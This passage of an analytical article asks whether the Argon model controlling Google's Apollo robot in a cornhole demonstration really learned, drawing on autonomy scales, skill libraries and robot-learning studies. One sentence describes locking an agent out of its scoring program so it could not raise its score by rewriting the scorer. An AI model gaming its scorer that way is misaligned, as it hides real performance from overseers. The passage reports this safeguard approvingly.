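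So the engineers also learned from the robot's failures and put the lessons into the prompt. If the DeepMind team revised its cornhole prompt between sessions, people did some of the learning before the publicized session. This would be normal practice, and it wouldn't contradict Di Palo, since a better-worded prompt is easy to forget when listing what went into a demonstration. But it would be harder to tell how much of the improvement came from Argon.

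### What a cornhole harness could have contained

The three examples of robot control in Rao's post are Spot, the mug and the Scrabble tiles. Neither Antipov nor 何 quoted a prompt for cornhole. Such a prompt would fit best under the post's heading of research and self-improvement, which covers improving a robot's actions in simulation and on hardware. The prompts for the other robots make it very likely that Argon had a harness for Apollo too, but they don't prove what was in it.

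The cornhole throws must have used a different harness from the mug task. The mug harness has no command for throwing, and its sample speeds run from three to ten centimetres a second, if the units are metres, as they appear to be for positions. The throw in the example needs 67 times the highest of those speeds. The five actions that Boston Dynamics allowed for Spot wouldn't have been enough for cornhole either.

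Somebody, or Argon itself, therefore had to create a way of throwing, and its design could change what the demonstration shows. If the harness had a single command, throw(speed, angle, release), Argon could change only three numbers when a bag fell short, each named for what it does. An engineer would already have made the hardest decision by including the release point as a setting.

If a harness accepted only a file of joint angles, Argon would have to supply 350 numbers, one for each of seven joints at 50 moments in the swing, plus the timing of the fingers. If it then watched a bag fall short and worked out that the hand should open two centimetres further along the arc, it would have found the release point itself. That would take considerable reasoning, and Thakur's claim would look much stronger.

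The description fits both harnesses equally well, since in each case the release point moves by a few centimetres and the bags go in. Argon's mapping of the person's swing onto Apollo's joints doesn't show that the second harness was used, because Argon could have done that mapping and then written its own throw command with three settings. In that case, the choice of settings would also be Argon's work.

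Google's researchers dealt with the same question much better in their Minecraft paper, by stating which specific kinds of help the agents did and did not have. Faldor and colleagues wrote that the agents used only the standard version of Mineflayer, a public library for controlling players, and that nobody had scouted the world in advance, written other tools for the game, assigned roles to the agents or programmed any game logic. They also disclosed that the game was set to Easy.

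Mineflayer is also a harness, and the agents could not have made progress without one. But its developers had published it for anyone who wanted to make a Minecraft bot, so nobody had designed it for killing the dragon with Argon. It seems more useful to ask whether a harness was built for the task than whether the model had tools at all. If Apollo's harness was a general one that engineers also used for folding clothes and moving boxes, Argon did most of the work specific to cornhole. If the engineers built it for throwing bags, they did a good part of that work themselves.

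### What "scripted" can mean

"Scripted" has at least three meanings in robotics, so a sceptic could call the cornhole demonstration scripted and a Google engineer could deny it, even if they agreed on all the facts.

In the strictest sense, a robot is scripted if people have programmed its movements in advance and it repeats them whatever happens, as many factory robots do. If 何's account is right, the cornhole demonstration wasn't scripted in this sense, because Argon derived the swing from the video and changed the release between throws. Each throw probably did run as a fixed movement from start to finish, but Argon had chosen the movement.

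People can also set the steps and leave the choices within them to the model. The mug prompt mostly does this, giving the order of commands and leaving the positions and angles to Argon. The cornhole prompt may have done the same, since the researchers designed the sequence from video to simulation to robot, but it isn't clear whether they put that sequence in the prompt or just asked Argon to learn from the video. The last step matters most for Thakur's claim. Argon would have had to diagnose the throw itself if it was told only to improve it, but not if it was told to adjust the release point until the bag went in.

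In the loosest sense, researchers fix only the tools and limits, and the model can invent its own ways to combine the tools. In Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence*, a post about an older model, the prompt supplies functions for finding an object, choosing a grasp and moving a gripper. The model produced two plans for getting a banana into a bowl. The robot could carry the banana to the bowl and drop it, or lift the banana, move the bowl underneath and let go.

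Boston Dynamics saw it as an advantage that the model could only do what Spot's programming interface allowed, because this kept the robot predictable. When a command was impossible, the harness returned a plain-language message, for example that Spot couldn't pick something up while its hand was full, and the model adjusted its plan. Every robot run by a general model is scripted in the loose sense that its interface limits what the model can do, so calling Spot scripted isn't much of a criticism.

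### Rating the autonomy, function by function

Researchers have built scales for describing how independently a machine works. Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, divided a task into sensing, planning and acting, and asked whether a person, the robot or both together do each of them. The answers lead to ten levels. Four are useful for cornhole, along with plain manual work:

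- **Batch processing** (level 4): a person makes the plan and the robot carries it out.
- **Decision support** (level 5): both work on the plan, but the person chooses it.
- **Executive control** (level 8): a person sets an abstract goal, and the robot plans and acts.
- **Supervisory control** (level 9): the robot does everything while a person watches and can take over.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy by the role that remains for the user. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. As autonomy increases, the user becomes a collaborator who shares the work, then a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, then an approver who signs off risky steps or helps when the agent is stuck. At the highest level, the user is an observer with an off switch.

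| Function | Robot scale | Agent scale |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the game | Manual | Operator |
| Building the simulation and practising | Executive control | Observer, unless Argon asked for help |
| Correcting throws, if people only watched | Supervisory control | Observer |
| Correcting throws, if someone approved each change | Decision support | Approver |
| Fetching the bag, if a person did it | Manual | Outside the scale |
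| Stopping the session | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

A single rating for the whole demonstration would therefore be misleading. An average would be too, because it would depend on how finely someone divided the task. For example, counting camera calibration and safety limits as separate functions would lower the average without changing what Argon did.

The rating on the robot scale also depends on what counts as the robot. If Argon is part of it, the robot may have reached supervisory control when correcting its throws. If the robot is only Apollo, with its motors and control software, it was closer to batch processing, since its plans came from outside. Beer and colleagues were writing about people and robots, and a general model running in a data centre isn't clearly either.

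The same arrangement can also rank higher on one scale than on another. Suppose that Argon proposed each new release point and an engineer had to approve it before Apollo threw. This would be the second-highest of five levels on the agent scale, because the user has little left to do, but only the fifth of ten on the robot scale, because a person must still approve the plan.

The Minecraft run is easier to rate than the cornhole session. Faldor and colleagues reported that they had no reason to intervene, so they count as observers on the agent scale, and the run corresponds to supervisory control on the robot scale. A similar statement about the cornhole session would settle which of the two rows for correcting throws applies.

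Knowing whether an engineer approved every throw wouldn't settle how capable Argon is, however. Feng and colleagues argued that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from a system's capability. Developers can closely supervise a very able model or let a poor one run unattended. If an engineer did approve every throw, the session would get a lower rating for autonomy, but Argon might have made the same corrections without approval.

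## In what sense did the system learn from its own experience?

Apollo's throws could improve only if some part of the system kept what earlier throws had revealed, whether or not an engineer approved each change. The system could have kept this information in four places. The simplest is a throw setting, such as a release point moved two centimetres further along the swing. The second is notes in the model's current session, meaning the text and pictures from earlier throws that Argon can still use when it chooses the next change. The third is a collection of files with code or written advice for later sessions, which roboticists call a skill library. The fourth is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input, which training can change.

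| Where the lesson stays | Support in the cornhole accounts | The next day | With the board moved | On another robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw setting | Stated | Works if someone saved it and nothing has changed | May be wrong | Almost certainly wrong |
| Notes in the session | Very likely | Gone, unless someone kept the session | Useful if they give the cause | Partly useful |
| Saved code or skills | Open | Still there | Depends on what the code calculates | The method may work, but the numbers won't |
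| Model's weights | None | Still there | Useful if training covered other distances | Possibly useful |

The release point moved by a few centimetres, as 何 reported, so a throw setting changed. Notes in the session are very likely because Argon observed each result before choosing the next shift. (The exception would be a correction program that Argon wrote once and left to run.)

Saved code is harder to judge. Argon wrote the simulation as a program, and files remain after a session ends, so there was probably something to reuse. But neither 何 nor Antipov reported that anyone began a second session with that code.

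Neither of them mentioned retraining Argon. Google was already selling the model to developers, and a few throws are far too little data to justify retraining a model that size.

### The next day, at six metres, with another hand

If the team switched everything off after the seventh successful throw and loaded the corrected release point the next morning, Apollo would probably throw well, provided that the bag, the board and the fingers behaved as before. They might not, since the juggling robot once had to relearn its throws after someone cleaned its hands.

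If the team kept only the original video and opened a new session, Argon would be no better at cornhole than before Apollo threw its first bag. It would probably produce a similar swing and miss in a similar way.

When the board moves, whether a saved correction still works depends on whether it was written as a distance or a time. In the earlier example of a four-metre throw, with a 30-degree release and a 70-centimetre arm, fingers that open three milliseconds early make the bag land about 17 centimetres short. Releasing it two centimetres further along the arc corrects this. In a six-metre throw the hand has to move at about 8.2 metres a second instead of 6.7, so it covers almost 2.5 centimetres in those three milliseconds. A saved instruction to release two centimetres further along would therefore leave the bag about five centimetres short, which is most of the distance from the middle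 of the hole to its rim. An instruction to open the hand three milliseconds later would still be right.

Both numbers would be useless on a robot with different fingers. Advice to measure the fingers' delay before the first throw would still help, but Argon could have written that advice only after identifying the delay as the cause.

### When nobody has to fetch the bag

A robot that needs a person to reset the scene can't collect much experience. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA and two American universities that avoids this problem by repeating four steps on real robots: reset the scene, run the current policy, check the outcome and revise the policy. Coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, make the revisions.

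People had to help set up the system. For each task, they supplied a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. The agents used these recordings to write a program that scored each attempt. They also wrote programs to reset the scene, and people assessed the results. After that, the agents could run the scoring and reset programs but not change them, which kept an agent from raising its score by rewriting the scorer.

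Xiao and colleagues concentrated on four tasks for two-armed robots:

- pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, a standard test called Push-T
- putting pins into holes four millimetres wide
- seating a graphics processor in its socket on a motherboard
- cutting the tail off a zip tie

They compared three agents on the block and the pins: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. All three models are older than Argon.

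The headline result is a 99% success rate, but this counts an attempt as successful if the robot manages the task within eight tries. NVIDIA's *ENPIRE*, the project's web page, labels it "pass@8". If the tries were independent and each worked with probability p, then

1 − (1 − p)⁸ = 0.99,

which gives p ≈ 0.44. A cornhole player who sank 44% of bags would get at least one of eight into the hole 99% of the time, but would sink seven in a row only about 0.3% of the time.

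The real success rate per try may be much higher than 44%. Xiao and colleagues wanted to include recovery in the measure, because the policy can respond to a failure when it retries. By that standard, two misses at cornhole followed by a hit would count as one success. For the pins they also required 50 successes in a row, though they may have allowed retries within each one.

Automatic resets also shortened the task, because the reset program could start the robot at the hardest part, for example with a pin already in its gripper above the hole. This is a sensible way to collect useful experience quickly, but it means the success rate mainly covers the insertion, not the whole job.

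Push-T shows why the real trials matter. The agents wrote rules for pushing the block, without training a neural network, and all three succeeded in simulation. Codex and Claude Code reached 95% in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long. On the real robots, two of them failed. Xiao and colleagues attributed the failures to friction, the robots' movements and the block's motion, which vary between trials and between machines in ways that a simulator doesn't reproduce.

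Argon's practice in simulation was also experience of a kind, and it may have produced most of the swing. But the Push-T result suggests that success in simulation does little to predict whether a coding agent can cope with the real machine. Thakur's claim about learning therefore depends mainly on Apollo's few real throws.

With automatic resets, several robots can also collect experience at once. Xiao and colleagues gave each of eight robots its own agent, and the agents copied one another's successful changes through Git, a standard tool for sharing code. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time for Push-T from about five hours to two, and for the pins from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The number of tokens needed to succeed rose much faster than the time fell.

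Some of the apparent learning in these experiments may be luck in the measurements. In NVIDIA's chart of the search for a better pin policy, a step labelled "re-evaluate" accounts for 12.5 percentage points of improvement, more than any of the training changes named beside it. If that step only retested an existing policy, the policy itself didn't improve.

Even if Argon learned from Apollo's throws, the video may not have been essential. In another experiment, on a simplified version of Push-T, Codex succeeded soonest when it could look at images directly. When it could not view them, it still succeeded sooner than a version that had to call a separate program to describe them. Without viewing the images, Codex could work from the robot's logs or write code to extract measurements from the images.

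In ENPIRE, the lessons were stored in the robot's policy, either as rules in a program or as the weights of a network trained for that one task. The coding models' own weights did not change. The same would be true of Apollo if Argon saved a better throwing program.

### Lessons that someone can read

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether lessons from one task could help with a different one. After the work with the pins, the agents wrote a summary of how their training methods had developed. The researchers then deleted the recordings, logs and trained networks, and gave only the summary to agents starting the graphics processor task, which achieved a high success rate. Such a summary begins as notes in a session and becomes a saved file, and its lessons can help even when the new task needs different movements.

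Argon can also use written notes over long periods. The four agents in the Minecraft run had a shared memory as well as the game's chat. They entered the dragon's dimension after about 13 and a half hours and needed another 13 to destroy the ten crystals that heal it. According to Faldor and colleagues, one of the team's strategies was to share what the agents had learned. If Apollo's harness included a similar memory, Argon could have left advice there for the next session.

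A skill library is a more organised form of such a memory. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built one for coding agents that control robots. Each entry describes how to recognise a failure, how to fix it and when the fix applies, sometimes with sample code. The agents save these entries rather than whole programs for a task because the same failure can occur in many tasks.

One entry came from a simulated robot that could see a radio on a table but couldn't get to it. The agent checked the record of each command and found that the robot had located the radio correctly, but its destination was within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, where the navigation software blocked movement to avoid a collision. The agent wrote a routine that tried other directions of approach, and the robot picked up the radio. The saved lesson is to try other directions whenever this kind of planning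 error keeps occurring near an obstacle, so it could also help a robot get to a soda can on a shelf.

Before an entry joins the library, a second agent that hasn't seen the original work has to try it. A coordinating agent admits the entry only if the second agent reproduces the success. This guards against plausible advice that came just before a success but didn't cause it.

Lu and colleagues found that a library from one set of simulated tasks raised success on longer, unfamiliar tasks to 31%, compared with 4% for an earlier coding agent that had no such library. The library also helped on a real robot that differed from the simulated one in both its body and its commands. Dickson (2026), in *From self-improving agents to self-improving robots*, gave the figures:

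| Task on the real robot | Without the saved skill | With the saved skill |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a soda can | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Moving a drawer | No successes | 11 of 20 |
| Tokens used, soda can | 61.9 million | 6.6 million |
| Tokens used, drawer | About 335 million | 81.7 million |

The improvement with the can would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if the skill made no difference. However, an agent may write a better program on one attempt than on another, and 20 trials of a single program can't show how much the agent's programs vary in quality. The drawer result is more convincing because the difference is so large.

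The agent in the simulation experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the one on the real robot used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the lesson seems to have passed between the two companies' models as ordinary text. This is a good reason not to insist that learning must happen in a model's weights.

ASPIRE also gathered skills directly on hardware. GPT-6 Astra, controlling the same two-armed robot, used skills it had acquired this way to solve a Rubik's Cube and became more efficient as it went on. A comparable result for Argon would be a skill file from the first cornhole session that made the second one shorter.

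Saved lessons can also remain useful after objects move. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes RAX, a newer method that practised simulated tasks for up to 20 episodes with the objects in their usual places. After the objects moved, it needed further practice on only five of 40 tasks, with at most five attempts on each. RAX beat ASPIRE in all four groups of tasks, by between 2 and 49 percentage points. The 49-point gap isn't a fair comparison, because ASPIRE could use only its library on those tasks and couldn't practise them. A better model also helps, since Lu and colleagues reported 99% across 80 tasks of this kind when they used Claude Opus 5.5.

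### Putting the lesson into the weights

For many researchers, learning means training, which changes a network's weights. *π∗0.6* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, describes a vision-language-action model that improved this way. The robot attempts a task, people step in to correct some of its mistakes, and the company trains the model on recordings of both the attempts and the corrections.

The training has to distinguish good actions from bad ones within a long attempt. It does so by estimating each action's advantage,

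A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is how well an attempt usually turns out from situation s, and Q(s, a) is how well it turns out if the robot takes action a there. Crumpling a shirt that was nearly folded has a negative advantage, and rescuing a bad fold has a positive one. During training, the model receives this estimate along with the recording, so it can later produce the kind of action that had a high advantage.

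The trained model could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, learning from the robot's trials and the human corrections more than doubled the work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains should last until someone retrains the model, and they don't depend on notes or a particular session. But the experience wasn't entirely the robot's own, because people supplied some of the corrections.

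Google DeepMind had worked on this kind of learning for years. In 2023, *RoboCat*, by Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, described a model for robot arms that could help produce its own training data. People steered a robot through a new task 100 to 1,000 times, and the researchers trained a specialised copy of the model on the recordings. The copy then practised by itself, and its attempts went into the training data for the next version of the general model.

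RoboCat needed automatic scoring and resets for the same reason ENPIRE did. The researchers trained image classifiers to recognise success, and they used one skill to reset the task after another, for example by having the robot remove a part it had just inserted. They also noted that a specialised copy could get worse at its original tasks. That risk would be another reason not to change the weights of a model as widely used as Argon to improve a robot's cornhole throws.

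However, Argon can help train another model. According to 智东西, it helped develop Gemini Robotics 2.5, the action model that Parada announced in November, by turning images of real scenes into simulations and generating thousands of practice variations. Together with real demonstrations, this data can help robots adapt to new places and objects. The new model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, up from none for its predecessor, and took down a hanging mug in 75%, up from 29%. 智东西 didn't separate Argon's contribution from the effect of the demonstrations and other changes.

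Google could teach an action model the cornhole correction in the same way, by generating thousands of simulated throws with the corrected release and training the model on them. There is no report that it did.

Rao's phrase "iterative self-improvement on hardware" doesn't specify which part of the system improves. For developers who use Argon over the internet, that part would normally be their robot's program or policy, since ordinary use of a model doesn't change its weights. "Self-improvement" in this sense means that the whole system gets better without a person choosing the changes.

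### Is "learning" the right word?

There is a good case that the system learned from its own experience. In his 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, Tom Mitchell wrote that a program learns from experience if its performance on some class of tasks improves with that experience. The definition doesn't mention weights or require the improvement to last. By this definition, the system learned if Apollo's later throws were better because of what Argon observed in the earlier ones. Aboaf used the word "learning" in the title *Task-Level Robot Learning* for a program that did little more than subtract the last miss from its aim.

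It would also be odd if whether the system learned depended entirely on whether someone saved a file. Saving the new release point to disk takes a fraction of a second and makes the correction permanent, but it doesn't change how the system arrived at it.

The case against saying the system learned depends on how broadly Mitchell's "class of tasks" is defined. If the task is throwing this bag at this board from this spot, a better release point is enough to count as learning. If it is cornhole, Apollo has to do better at other distances too, and if it is throwing in general, Argon should also do better with a ball or another robot. Thakur's statement that the model learned from its own experience probably makes people think of the wider tasks and expect Argon itself to be better at throwing afterwards, but there is no evidence that it was.

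One could also object that adjusting a setting isn't learning. When a shooter corrects a rifle's sight after a few shots, the next shots land closer to the target, but the rifle hasn't learned to shoot. The rifle is a fair comparison for Apollo's arm, which simply carried out a different command. Argon was more like the shooter, if it really chose the corrections. One difference is that a shooter would normally still remember the lesson a week later.

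"Experience" also has a more ambitious meaning in AI research. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay, the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that systems trained mainly on human data would be limited by what people already know. They expected future agents to learn mostly from data generated by their own actions in the world. Such agents would have a continuing stream of experience instead of short, separate conversations. They would act directly on their surroundings, judge success by real consequences rather than a person's opinion of a proposed action, and reason in ways that didn't merely copy human thinking.

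The cornhole loop has some of these features. Apollo acted in the real world, and whether a bag went through the hole didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the throw. But the swing began with a video of a person, Argon's general knowledge came largely from human writing and pictures, and the stream of experience lasted only a few throws. ENPIRE and *π∗0.6* are closer to what Silver and Sutton had in mind because they accumulate results over many trials, although people still choose the tasks.

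A second session would show how much of the lesson lasted. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own memory by relearning lists of syllables and calculating how much effort he had saved:

saving = (first effort − second effort) / first effort.

By the same formula, the saved skill for lifting a soda can reduced the agent's token use by 89%. Google could count Apollo's throws instead. If the first session took four real throws to get a bag into the hole and a new session the next day took one, the reduction would be 75%. The team could then move the board and repeat the test, starting some sessions with the saved release point, some with Argon's notes, and some with only the original video. If Argon needed as many throws with its notes as with the video alone, the notes would have preserved nothing useful.
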